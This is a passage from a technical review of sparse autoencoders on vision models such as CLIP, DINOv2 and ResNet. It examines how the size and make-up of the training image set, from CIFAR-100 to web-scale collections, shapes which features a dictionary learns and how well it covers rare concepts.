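| Fry | ViT-L/14, layer 22, CLS | 1.28 million, ImageNet | 65,536 | 26 | None, but most nearly useless | 86% |
| Daujotas, first run | ViT-bigG/14, final embedding | 1.4 million, ImageNet | 163,840 | Not given | 65% | 88% |
| Daujotas, second run | Final embedding of the same width | 5 million, LAION-2B | 81,920 | 60 | 26% | 65% |
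| Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal | ViT-L/14, layer 22, all tokens | 4.5 million, LAION-2B | 65,536 | 32 | None | 68% |

Fry's SAE and the last one in the table have the same layer number and dictionary size. Their training images differ, but so do their backbones' training data, the choice of tokens, the sparsity rule and L0. Each source also defines "dead" features differently. Fry checked half a million images, Daujotas checked the whole training set, and Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal checked the last 10 million vectors.

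Daujotas's two runs are the best matched pair. The second post names a slightly different CLIP model, ViT-g-14, but gives the same embedding width of 1,280, so the backbone may well be the same. Dictionary size and an unknown L0 may also have affected explained variance, so the change of dataset could account for most of the drop or only part of it.

The LAION runs have another advantage besides size. Their images come from the collection the backbone was trained on, so they contain roughly the mix of things it learned to represent. ImageNet has a different mix, and CIFAR-100's is narrower than ImageNet's.

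### A lower loss with the SAE inserted

Fry also replaced CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured CLIP's own training loss on ImageNet. Each photograph was paired with a caption made from its class name, such as "A photo of a border terrier". For image $i$ in a batch, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. CLIP averages this with the corresponding loss for each caption. Since the reconstruction loses information, we would expect the loss to rise. Instead it fell, from 1.895 to 1.775. It had already dropped below the original value within the first 40,000 training vectors.

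In the discussion under the post, Fry suggested that the cause was near-identical classes. ImageNet has 118 dog classes and 18 primate classes, and CLIP probably represents many of them by very similar vectors. The SAE adds some random error to each vector, which moves the vectors apart and, according to Fry, lowers the loss. As supporting evidence, Fry noted that the SAE's dog features mix many breeds, but also called the explanation "very hand-wavy".

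But random error alone should increase the loss. With only two captions, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct caption's score minus the wrong one's. If CLIP can't tell two breeds apart, $m = 0$ and the loss is 0.69. If random error then raises $m$ to 1 for half of the images and lowers it to −1 for the other half, the losses become 0.31 and 1.31, which average 0.81. Drifting apart therefore lowers the loss only if the images tend to drift towards their own captions.

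Error can also lower the loss by making CLIP less confident. Suppose CLIP gets three images right with a lead of 4 and one wrong by the same margin. The average loss is 1.02, nearly all of it from the one confident mistake. Halving every lead reduces the average to 0.63 without changing any answers. Error in random directions tends to shrink the leads because it makes an image less similar to every caption. CLIP is likely to make confident mistakes on similar breeds, so Fry may be right that the improvement comes from them, even if his explanation of how it arises is wrong.

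A commenter proposed that the SAE works as a filter. CLIP's vectors contain a lot of information that is useful on the web but irrelevant to ImageNet classes, and an SAE trained on ImageNet drops much of it, leaving vectors better suited to ImageNet. Fry agreed. On either account, there is no reason to expect the same improvement on web images.

The improvement doesn't seem common either. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lists the loss for 24 L1 SAEs in the first six layers of a smaller CLIP model, and it rises in every case, by between 0.003 and 1.107. These SAEs are much earlier in the network than Fry's, so the two results don't contradict each other.

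If the filter explanation is right, an SAE trained on CIFAR-100 could lower CLIP's loss on CIFAR-100 because it discards CLIP's information about objects absent from that dataset, such as violins. A lower loss on the SAE's training dataset would then be a sign of poor coverage.

### One CLIP model, three training sets

Joseph and colleagues also trained SAEs of the same size on the same CLIP model with different images, which was not done in the 2024 posts. Their general-purpose SAEs used ImageNet. Others used CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, or Waterbirds, in which birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, about a tenth as many as CIFAR-100, although they added rotated, cropped and mirrored copies.

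Joseph and colleagues tested whether switching off a few latents could remove a misleading cue. CLIP relies too much on the background when it classifies the birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and on blond hair when it classifies the gender of the faces. They used labels to find the latents that are more active when the cue is present, set them to zero, and measured accuracy in the worst group, the combination of class and cue where CLIP is least accurate. The table gives the result at the best layer when the other groups are allowed to lose up to 4% accuracy.

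| Task and $k$ | CLIP alone | ImageNet SAE | SAE trained on the task's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, $k = 64$ | 77.8% | 84.4% | 86.1% |
| CelebA, $k = 128$ | 77.8% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds, $k = 64$ | 22.4% | 30.8% | 30.2% |

The training set made almost no difference. All the CelebA figures are multiples of 1/180, so the worst group probably has 180 images, and the gaps between the SAEs are three images and one image. The Waterbirds gap is about four images out of 642. Switching off random latents changed very little, so the chosen latents carry information about the cue. On Waterbirds, the ImageNet SAE helped at five layers and the Waterbirds SAE at two, but some of the ImageNet SAE's gains are tiny. Under a stricter rule that also required overall accuracy to hold up, the Waterbirds SAE had no effect at any layer, and the ImageNet SAE with the same $k$ didn't improve the worst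 group either.

This is the best evidence so far that a small training set can yield useful features from a good backbone. But the case favours the small sets, because hair colour and background vary a great deal within them, so an SAE is likely to learn those directions. The method also switches off a group of latents at once, which can work even if no single latent in the group represents one concept cleanly. The results don't show how many of CLIP's other concepts the Waterbirds dictionary lost.

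Another experiment on CLIP suggests that the training data mainly affects the less used features. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* varied the ratio of image embeddings to text embeddings in the SAE's training data. With more text, the SAE learned more concepts specific to text, but the concepts that contributed most to the reconstructions stayed the same. If the same holds when only the images change, a CIFAR-100 dictionary might share its most used features with an ImageNet dictionary and differ in the rest. This is a guess, because replacing one image dataset with another isn't the same as adding captions.

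### What current releases train on

ImageNet has remained a standard choice. Joseph and colleagues chose it for their general-purpose SAEs to fill the dictionary with as many of CLIP's features as possible, and Pach and colleagues and Stevens and colleagues use it too. It still leaves many features uncovered, or at least hard to reach. Joseph and colleagues took a quarter of the latents in CLIP's last layer and turned each one up to see which words CLIP then matched to the image. This reached about 550 words of a 5,000-word vocabulary, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the neurons. A larger sample would presumably reach more, and some words may be out of reach because CLIP has no direction for them, so the figure doesn't cleanly measure what ImageNet lacks.

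SAEs for models that combine vision and language are often trained on mixed data instead. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang (2025) trained an SAE inside such a model on the data for LLaVA-NeXT, which answers questions about images.

The number of distinct images used to train a released SAE can be hard to determine. Prisma, an open-source toolkit for interpreting vision models, distributes CLIP SAEs with 49,152 latents, the same size as those of Joseph and colleagues. The model card for one of them, *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, lists 122,875,904 training images. This equals 29,999 batches of 4,096, so the figure almost certainly includes repeats. If the images came from ImageNet, each was used about 96 times, whereas Joseph and colleagues report a single pass for their ImageNet SAEs.

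## Dictionaries trained on a few thousand labelled images

Several recent SAEs were trained on image sets about the size of CIFAR-100 or much smaller, mostly labelled classification sets. Their backbones had all been pretrained on far more images, so these experiments test whether a small set is enough to find directions that a good backbone already has.

### An SAE fitted to CIFAR-100 activations

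In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) fitted an SAE to CIFAR-100 activations from ResNet-18, a small convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Flovik first trained the network further on CIFAR-100, where it reached about 80% accuracy. The activations were the 512-entry vectors just before the classification layer. The full training set gives 50,000 of them, one per image, and Flovik trained the SAE for 1,000 passes over the data. The paper doesn't give the number of latents.

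Unlike a standard SAE, this one has no ReLU, so its latents can be negative and are almost never exactly zero. The L1 penalty keeps most of them small, but L0, which counts nonzero latents, would not be a meaningful measure of sparsity.

Flovik interpreted the latents by averaging each one's activation over the images of each class. Latent 19 responds mainly to aquarium fish, while latent 4 responds to babies, boys and girls. Classes shared latents more than they did on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where a single latent tended to dominate each class. Flovik attributes the sharing to the simplicity of the SAE and the greater variety of the images. But perhaps a good dictionary should contain a latent shared by babies, boys and girls. Class averages also show only how latents relate to classes, so they would miss a latent for "facing left", whose average would be similar in every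 class.

Flovik then tested whether the latents matter to the classifier. Suppressing a latent with atom $d$ means shrinking the weight that connects activation entry $j$ to class $i$:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\; 1-\alpha\,|d_j|).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, an entry loses all its weight where the atom's value is 0.5 and keeps 80% where it is 0.1. Suppressing latent 19 lowered accuracy on aquarium fish. Accuracy on the other 99 classes changed little at moderate values of $\alpha$ and more at high ones.

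So latent 19 overlaps with what the classifier uses to recognise aquarium fish, but this is little evidence of the dictionary's quality. On Imagenette, Flovik got a similar result with ROME, a weight-editing method that needs one example image and no SAE. Ten Imagenette SAEs with different random seeds also learned different latents but had nearly identical suppression curves. Because different dictionaries can pass the test, as can a method that doesn't use one, passing it can't show that CIFAR-100 produced a good dictionary. Flovik also didn't train a comparison SAE on a larger image collection, so we can't tell what the CIFAR-100 dictionary is missing.

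### Aircraft parts or aircraft types

The SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* used fewer images but many vectors from each. FGVC-Aircraft contains 10,000 photographs of 70 aircraft families, such as the Boeing 737. The classifier and the SAE were both trained on the training split of 8,000 images. The classifier, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, started from ImageNet weights and was only fine-tuned on the aircraft photographs. Its last stage produces one vector for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid over the image, so the SAE had 392,000 training vectors for its 8,192 latents.

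The SAE explains 99.8% of the variance on the test split, so it hasn't merely memorised its training vectors. However, the paper doesn't report L0, and each vector has only 768 entries. An SAE that uses several hundred latents at once could reach this figure without learning anything interpretable.

For each latent, the paper also collects the 50 test patches that activate it most, and it studies eight hand-picked latents closely. One responds to the passenger windows of airliners, and another to the struts between a biplane's wings. Since the patches come from images that weren't used in training, these latents can't just be stored training examples.

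These latents may detect aircraft types rather than parts, though. For three of the eight, all 50 patches show a single family. One of those three responds mostly to rear landing gear, but only on Boeing 737s, and it sometimes responds to the engine region instead, so it may represent "737" more than "landing gear". The window latent is a better candidate for a part, since 22% of its patches show other families. All of these counts are less reliable than they seem, because the test split has about 14 images per family on average and many of the 50 patches probably come from the same few photographs.

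The type-specific latents may come from the backbone, because the classifier had to learn to separate the families. Training a second SAE on the same photographs, using activations from ConvNeXt with its original ImageNet weights, could test this.

The paper also tests whether the eight latents affect the classifier. Blurring a 3 by 3 block of grid cells around the most active patch lowered the score of the correct class by 4.50 on average and changed the prediction in 22.0% of cases. Blurring a random block lowered the score by 1.07 on average and changed the prediction in 4.5% of cases. Random blocks probably contain more sky, so part of the difference may only reflect that the aircraft matters more than the background. Setting the latent to zero across the whole image lowered the score by only 0.098 and never changed a prediction. Zeroing random latents had almost no effect, but this is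 a weak control because a random latent is often already inactive. The latents point to image regions the classifier relies on, but each carries only a small part of the evidence.

### Scoring features through captions

Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three image sets, three backbones (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) and three SAE types. The first image set, CUB-200, contains photographs of 200 bird species. They list 5,794 images for it, which is the size of its standard test split; the training split has 5,994. The second, Caltech-101, contains everyday objects and animals, and they list 4,572 images for it. The third is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes of about 200 images each. They split Caltech-101 and the ImageNet subset into equal halves for training and validation.

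Every SAE has 12,288 latents, more than the number of images in CUB or Caltech-101. But the SAEs train on patches, and DINOv2 produces about 1.5 million patch vectors from CUB.

Their main measure is the automated interpretability score, for which the language model Gemma explains a latent from captions generated by LLaVA 1.5 and then predicts its activations, which are whole numbers from 0 to 10. For latent 4762 of an SAE trained on CUB with DINOv2, Gemma's explanation, based on five images, was that the latent responds to green vegetation. Its predictions for the 160 grid cells of ten other images had a correlation of 0.76 with the true activations.

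The explanation scored well but doesn't mention sky, although one of the cells used for it showed only a cloudy sky. That cell's activation was 6, the same as for a leaf and higher than for a lawn. The latent may respond to background in general, and in bird photographs the background is often vegetation.

The average scores for 200 latents per SAE were much lower:

| SAE type and backbone | CUB-200 | ImageNet subset | Caltech-101 |
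|---|---|---|---|
| L1, DINOv2 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| L1, ViT | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| L1, SigLIP | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| TopK, DINOv2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| TopK, ViT | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK, SigLIP | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit, DINOv2 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Matching pursuit, ViT | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Matching pursuit, SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Two of the three SAE types are hardly sparse, so the low scores should not be blamed on the small image sets. On each patch, the L1 SAEs use about half of their latents (some 6,100) and the TopK SAEs use 20% (about 2,460). The patch vectors have only 768 entries (384 for DINOv2), so reconstruction is easy and training puts little pressure on these SAEs to find separate concepts. Only the matching pursuit SAEs, with about 100 active latents, are sparse in the usual sense.

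The L1 dictionaries may not have learned much. The largest overlap between two atoms is 0.3146 for DINOv2 on all three image sets, and 0.2111 for both ViT and SigLIP on all three. These values would be unlikely to match to four decimal places if the atoms had adapted to different images and backbones, so at least some atoms seem to have stayed at their random starting values. We would also expect a largest overlap of about 0.21 among 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions.

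Among the matching pursuit SAEs, those trained on the ImageNet subset score best with every backbone. That subset is the largest and most varied of the three, which fits the idea that more data helps. But each SAE's score comes from its own image set, and varied images may be easier to tell apart from their captions. A fair comparison would score all three dictionaries on the same images. Chiaburu and colleagues discuss the captions, the fixed grid and the language model as limitations, but not the size of the image sets.

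The scores also cover only 200 latents, or 1.6% of the dictionary. These have the highest average activation among latents active in more than 320 grid cells. Twenty images have exactly 320 cells, so a latent that fires on 20 images or fewer, such as one that had memorised a few photographs, would never receive a score.

### Do the scores agree with people and with each other?

Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score in a user study. Sixteen participants with usable answers explained two latents, for branches and for water, and then predicted activations on 20 images. Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88, while the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across the 14 images where the latent was active, Gemma's scores and the participants' scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This suggests that the score works for latents with an obvious meaning, but the study didn't test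 obscure ones. A control with shuffled captions scored about zero, so the captions carry information about the activations.

They also compared the score with six standard measures, including explained variance, sparsity and the monosemanticity score. They report that established interpretability metrics correlate neither with one another nor with the new score. But three pairs of measures did pass their correlation threshold of 0.6: the pairs formed by sparsity, the overlap between atoms and the distance of atoms from the data. Two of these correlations had the opposite sign from the one they expected. Neither the monosemanticity score nor the automated score correlated strongly with any other measure.

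Part of the disagreement probably comes from the design. Sparsity takes only three levels, one per SAE type, so a correlation with sparsity mostly compares the types. The monosemanticity score also depends heavily on the images. It is highest on CUB, where every image shows a bird, for all nine combinations of backbone and SAE type. The paper compares its scores, which are at most 0.106, with the 0.1 to 0.6 reported by Pach and colleagues, but this comparison isn't valid because the two formulas differ.

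For a CIFAR-100 dictionary, a good result on one measure therefore doesn't predict a good result on the others. Comparing two SAEs by monosemanticity score would be particularly misleading if one score came from CIFAR-100 images and the other from ImageNet.

### Birds with annotated attributes

Klotz and colleagues avoided captions by using attributes that people had already marked in the images. They trained SAEs for 50 passes on the training splits of CUB (just under 6,000 images) and COCO (everyday scenes, with more than ten times as many images). Each image contributed one vector, from either CLIP or DINOv2. The dictionaries have between 128 and 4,096 latents, and most of the SAEs use 32 per image.

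The procedure for matching a group of latents to an attribute starts with the latent that best fits the annotations. It then sets aside the images that latent accounts for and searches for another that fits the rest. The main experiments use at most three latents per attribute.

They made the edited image pairs for their follow-up test with an image generator, for instance by changing a bird's belly from solid to striped. The CUB version contains 2,933 pairs. The score is

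$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change, from the original image to the edited one, in whether any latent matched to the new attribute is active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the old attribute. If the latents for the new attribute switch on in 40% of pairs and those for the old one switch off in 30%, the score is $0.4 - (-0.3) = 0.7$. The maximum is 2. On COCO, where they only remove objects, it is 1.

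The trained SAEs clearly beat an untrained SAE and random activations, which both scored close to zero on this test. A few thousand images are therefore enough to learn some latents that respond to real attributes. The monosemanticity score, however, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. All SAE variants also matched the CUB annotations much less closely than linear classifiers trained with labels on the same vectors. The backbone has more information about the attributes than individual latents capture, so it isn't what limits these dictionaries.

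Larger dictionaries didn't reliably help. On CUB, the match with the annotations peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch, and at 256 for Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. For TopK, the match kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. The extra latents probably fit accidental patterns in the annotations.

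On COCO, matches improved up to a larger dictionary size, about 512 to 1,024 latents, and the TAPAScore usually declined only beyond that. Klotz and colleagues attribute the difference to COCO's greater visual complexity. The number of training images may also matter. If each image activates 32 latents, the average latent in a dictionary of $n$ latents trained on $N$ images is active on $32N/n$ of them. For CUB, that is about 375 images at 512 latents and 47 at 4,096. For CIFAR-100, it would be 391 at 4,096. By this crude measure, CIFAR-100 could support a dictionary about eight times as large as CUB could, if its images were equally informative.

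### What 32 pixels leave out

CIFAR-100's images are less informative because they are only 32 by 32 pixels. When one is enlarged to 224 by 224 for CLIP or DINOv2, a 14-by-14 patch covers only 2 by 2 original pixels. The patch contains 588 numbers (14 × 14 × 3 colour channels), but the original image has only 12 for that area. Smooth enlargement mixes in some neighbouring pixels without adding detail.

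The finest pattern the original can hold alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. After enlargement, one light and one dark stripe span 14 pixels, the full width of a patch. In a photograph taken at 224 pixels, the same patch could hold seven pairs of stripes. An enlarged CIFAR image therefore cannot show fur, ripples or feather patterns within a patch.

Small parts also disappear. A Boeing 737-800 is about 39 metres long, so if it spans an image 32 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.2 metres. Its windows are roughly half a metre apart, which puts more than two in each pixel. No SAE could learn the aircraft paper's window feature from such images. If a bird spans the image, a beak one tenth of its length is about three pixels long, which is enough to show that the beak is there but hardly enough to show its shape.

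Whole objects are much better preserved. ResNet-18's 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 shows that the images still contain most of the information needed to tell 100 classes apart. We should therefore expect a CIFAR-100 dictionary to have features for objects, overall shapes and colours, but not for textures and small parts. More passes over the images or a better SAE can't add those missing features.

### Class detectors and memorised images

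If mostly object-level information remains, many latents may detect the dataset's classes. Such a latent can look coherent even if it doesn't respond to the object itself, because images of a class usually have more in common than the object. For example, if most CIFAR-100 photographs of aquarium fish show a bright fish against dark water, a latent could respond to that colour scheme and still separate the class well.

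Fine-tuning the backbone on the same classes makes the dictionary more likely to learn class detectors. Chiaburu and colleagues mention neural collapse, in which a classifier's late-layer vectors cluster around one average per class. In the extreme case, 100 atoms, one for each class average, would reconstruct the vector of every CIFAR-100 image with a single active latent. They would work equally well on the test images, which come from the same classes. Explained variance on held-out images can therefore help detect memorisation, but it can be high even when the latents are only class detectors.

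A better check is how well the SAE reconstructs the differences within a class. Suppose 80% of the variance lies between the class averages, and an SAE explains 88% of the total. If it reconstructs the class averages exactly, the 12% it fails to explain is all within-class variance. The SAE then explains only 8 of the 20 percentage points of within-class variance, or 40%.

Another check is to train an SAE on CIFAR-100 without any images of girls. If it has learned a general feature for children, it should still have a latent that fires on girls. Flovik's latent 4 would be a good candidate for this test. One could test latent 19 on photographs of fish on a plate and of other brightly coloured objects against dark water. Edited pairs like those of Klotz and colleagues would make a cleaner test, because only one property changes within each pair.

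Some latents do not appear to be class detectors. On Imagenette, Flovik found a latent for tower-like shapes that fires on both churches and old petrol pumps. The CUB dictionaries have latents for branches, water and vegetation, which are not specific to a bird species. Backgrounds vary within and across species, so even a dataset of only birds contains many examples of these backgrounds.

Memorisation is a separate risk, which rises as the number of distinct vectors per latent falls. The aircraft SAE had about 48 vectors per latent. Klotz and colleagues' largest CUB dictionary had only 1.5, giving it much more capacity to store individual images.

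A direct check is to compare each atom with its closest training vector. Chiaburu and colleagues do this with the OOD ("out of distribution") score, which is one minus the average similarity. A score of 0 would mean that every atom copies a training vector. Their scores range from 0.59 to 0.87, so the typical atom isn't a copy. Because the score is an average, a minority of atoms could still be copies. It also uses the raw vectors, so it could miss an atom that stored the difference between a patch and the average patch. Reporting explained variance on both training and test images at the same L0 would help to catch such cases.

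### Where a small set is enough

None of this matters much if the question is only about the small dataset. Someone who wants to know why a classifier confuses boys with girls on CIFAR-100 needs directions that vary across those images, so a violin feature wouldn't help. Coverage of the backbone's other concepts matters only for claims about the backbone in general.

A small set can even be better than a large one if it concentrates on the subject. ImageNet has about 1,280 images per class and only a few classes of aircraft, so the 8,000 aircraft photographs may contain more examples of windows, struts and landing gear than all of ImageNet. CUB covers birds in similar depth and includes detailed annotations.

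CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, fewer than half as many as ImageNet, and they show far less detail. It is convenient, though, because an SAE trains quickly on one vector per image and the labels make it easy to check for class detectors. CIFAR-100 is therefore reasonable for studying a CIFAR-100 classifier or trying out a new SAE method, but it is a poor source of features for describing CLIP or DINOv2 as a whole.

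## How often a concept must appear to get a feature of its own

An SAE can't learn a violin feature from images that contain no violins. It is harder to say whether it can learn one when only a handful of images in a small dataset contain violins. The best evidence on how common a concept must be comes from a language model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of three sizes on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and checked which of several hundred concepts had a feature.

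### Elements, cities, animals and foods

They picked 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had to be a single word with few other meanings, and the words ranged from common to very rare. To look for a feature, they gave Sonnet a prompt containing the concept and took the five latents most active on the last token (a word or part of one). Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether the concept, or some part of it, was the main subject of any explanation.

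They estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name in text resembling the SAE training data. Common elements almost always had a feature, and elements that rarely or never appeared in the text did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the cut-off frequency was similar in all four categories.

| Latents | Dead latents | Live latents | One divided by live latents |
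|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 in 1.03 million tokens |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of getting its own feature at a frequency slightly below the value in the last column. The relevant count here is live latents. The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones.

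Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law, under which the $n$-th most common thing is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common. If a dictionary with $N$ live latents covers the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them is $1/N$ as frequent as the most common. Reaching concepts ten times rarer then takes ten times as many live latents. If each feature needs a fixed number of examples, the training data also has to grow in proportion to $N$, but they assumed this and didn't measure it.

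Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Sonnet can list them all. When a concept has no feature of its own, other features can sometimes represent it in combination. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

The test for having a feature was fairly lenient. It started from the most active latents, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming latents after the examples that activate them most, because most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. A stricter definition would probably leave more of the rare concepts without a feature. Searching for names is also a rough measure of frequency, since it counts every use of "lead" as a mention of the metal. This is one reason to test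 SAEs on artificial data with known frequencies.

A bigger problem for our purposes is that the SAE was trained on nearly the same mix of text as Sonnet. Concepts that were rare in one were rare in the other, so the result might reflect how often a concept appeared in Sonnet's training text rather than in the SAE's. For an SAE trained on CIFAR-100, the two frequencies are very different, because CLIP's training data probably includes many violins and CIFAR-100 has none.

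Some concepts may also lack a feature because their geometry doesn't suit the SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of SAE can isolate only concepts with a certain geometry. A ReLU encoder needs a flat boundary between a concept's activation vectors and all the others, while TopK is suited to concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. More images wouldn't fix such a mismatch, so a comparison between datasets should use the same type of SAE.

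### Why training neglects rare concepts

The training loss is an average over all activation vectors, so an error that affects few of them barely matters. Suppose a concept appears in a small share $p$ of the vectors and adds a component of length $a$ to each, at right angles to all the other atoms. Without a latent for the concept, the SAE has an extra squared error of $a^2$ on each of these vectors. With one, an L1 SAE reconstructs a length of $a - \lambda/2$, and the remaining error and the penalty add up to $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

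$$p\left(a^2 - \lambda a + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = p\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

Giving a concept its own latent reduces the average loss in proportion to the concept's frequency, $p$. This also holds in a TopK SAE, but there an active latent takes the place of another one. If the concept's latent removes an error of $a^2$ and the displaced latent would have removed $b^2$, the average loss falls by $p(a^2 - b^2)$.

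If $a = 1$ and the penalty is negligible, a latent for a concept that appears in 1 of 10,000 ImageNet images reduces the average error per image by 0.0001. More than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dogs, so another dog latent that reduced the error on each dog image by 0.01 would reduce the average by about 0.001, ten times as much. As long as such refinements are available, training tends to use the next latent for dogs.

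Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries both split existing features and added new ones. The smallest dictionary had a single San Francisco feature, which split into two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest one.

A concept can also be too common to get a feature of its own. The bias accounts for the average activation, so the variance left for a latent to explain is $p(1-p)a^2$, which shrinks again as $p$ approaches 1. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* subtracts the average activation before training, which has the same effect.

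### Five photographs of a concept

The table shows how many examples a rare concept would have in the image collections that researchers use. Its last row assumes one vector per image, 65,536 latents and $k = 32$.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k | 4.5 million web images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of a concept found in 1 of 10,000 | 5 | 128 | 450 |
| Images of a concept found in 1 of 100,000 | 0.5 | 13 | 45 |
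| Average activations per latent in one pass | 24 | 625 | 2,197 |

A concept with an expected count of 0.5 has a 61% chance of not appearing at all. The average of 24 activations also overstates how often latents for rare concepts fire. A latent for something common, such as green backgrounds, may fire on thousands of images, which leaves fewer than 24 activations for many of the others.

The rule from Sonnet does not hold at this scale. Under that rule, a CIFAR-100 dictionary with 65,536 live latents should have an even chance of containing a feature for a concept found in about 1 of 65,536 images, which is less than one image in the training set. Templeton and colleagues had enough text to use each token only once, so the main limit was the number of latents. On CIFAR-100 there can be more latents than images, so the limit is the number of images.

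To see what a shortage of examples does, suppose the atom for a rare concept points along the average of what the other latents leave unexplained in its images. In each image, this remainder consists of the concept, with length 1, and other content of length 2 in a random direction. Averaging over $n$ images shrinks the other content to about $2/\sqrt{n}$, so the atom's cosine similarity to the true concept direction is about

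$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4/n}}.$$

That is 0.75 for 5 images, 0.87 for 13, 0.96 for 45 and 0.98 for 128. The lengths are invented, and the content of real images is not random, but a latent learned from five photographs can clearly pick up a lot of whatever else they happen to share. It may then fire on those five and on few other images of the concept.

Training an SAE for more passes over a small dataset repeats the dataset's accidental patterns. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained a language-model SAE further on a seed set of 9,200 tokens from physics papers. Repeated passes over the seed set improved the results on other physics papers but worsened them on physics text written as instructions. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the SAE had overfitted to the structure of the papers.

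Rare features are also difficult to check. CIFAR-100's test set has 10,000 images, so we would expect it to contain one image of a concept that appears in 1 in 10,000 images. We can learn very little about the latent's recall from whether it fires on that one image.

The table applies the same frequency to every collection, but real frequencies differ. Aquarium fish make up 1% of CIFAR-100 and goldfish about 0.1% of ImageNet, so the fish are ten times as common in CIFAR-100 but appear in fewer than half as many photographs. A dictionary trained on CIFAR-100 should do best on the dataset's own classes and on things common to many of them, and worst on objects that appear incidentally in more varied collections.

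### Camels that always stand on sand

Even thousands of examples aren't enough if a concept never appears without another one, like the rulers that always lay on wood. Suppose that every camel in the training images stands on sand and no other image shows sand. In the notation of Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions $v_i$ with coefficients $h_i$ that are never negative. If the sand coefficient is always $c$ times the camel coefficient, then

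$$h_{\text{camel}}v_{\text{camel}} + h_{\text{sand}}v_{\text{sand}} = h_{\text{camel}}\,(v_{\text{camel}} + c\,v_{\text{sand}}).$$

Only the sum in brackets affects the data, and infinitely many pairs of directions have the same sum, so having five million such photographs instead of 500 makes no difference. Chen and colleagues prove that their training method recovers every feature, but only for data that meets certain conditions.

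The backbone may well represent camels and sand separately, because its training images included camels in zoos and beaches without camels, but the SAE was not trained on those images.

In practice the overlap is rarely perfect, but a few exceptions may not be enough to give camels an atom of their own. Suppose sand now appears in many other images and has its own atom, and the SAE has one more latent for camels. The camel and sand components are orthogonal and have length 1, and $\lambda = 0.1$. As with "ruler on wood", an atom halfway between the two directions has a lower penalty for a camel on sand than separate camel and sand atoms, but it reconstructs camels on grass badly. The atom that minimises the average loss stays almost exactly halfway until about 6% of the camels, or 30 of 500, stand on something other than sand. It comes within 10 degrees of the pure camel direction only when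 about a fifth of them do.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a related problem in SAEs with too few latents. If a single latent has to represent two features, and one appears only with the other, mixing them gives the lowest reconstruction error. For example, if every image contains sand and half also contain a camel, the best single atom is 0.85 units of sand and 0.53 of camel. This mixing comes from minimizing reconstruction error, so it would happen even without a sparsity penalty.

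Adding latents removes this mixing but can cause feature absorption. With a third latent, our SAE could have one latent each for camels, sand, and camels on sand. The camel latent would then stay off for most camels, because the SAE can represent a camel on sand with one active latent instead of two. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) lists feature absorption among the weaknesses of SAEs.

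A larger collection helps with these problems if it includes exceptions to the usual pairings, such as camels in snow, in zoos or on cigarette packets. Choosing varied images may therefore help more than adding similar ones. CIFAR-100 probably has few exceptions for any one pair of concepts.

### One model, chat data or web text

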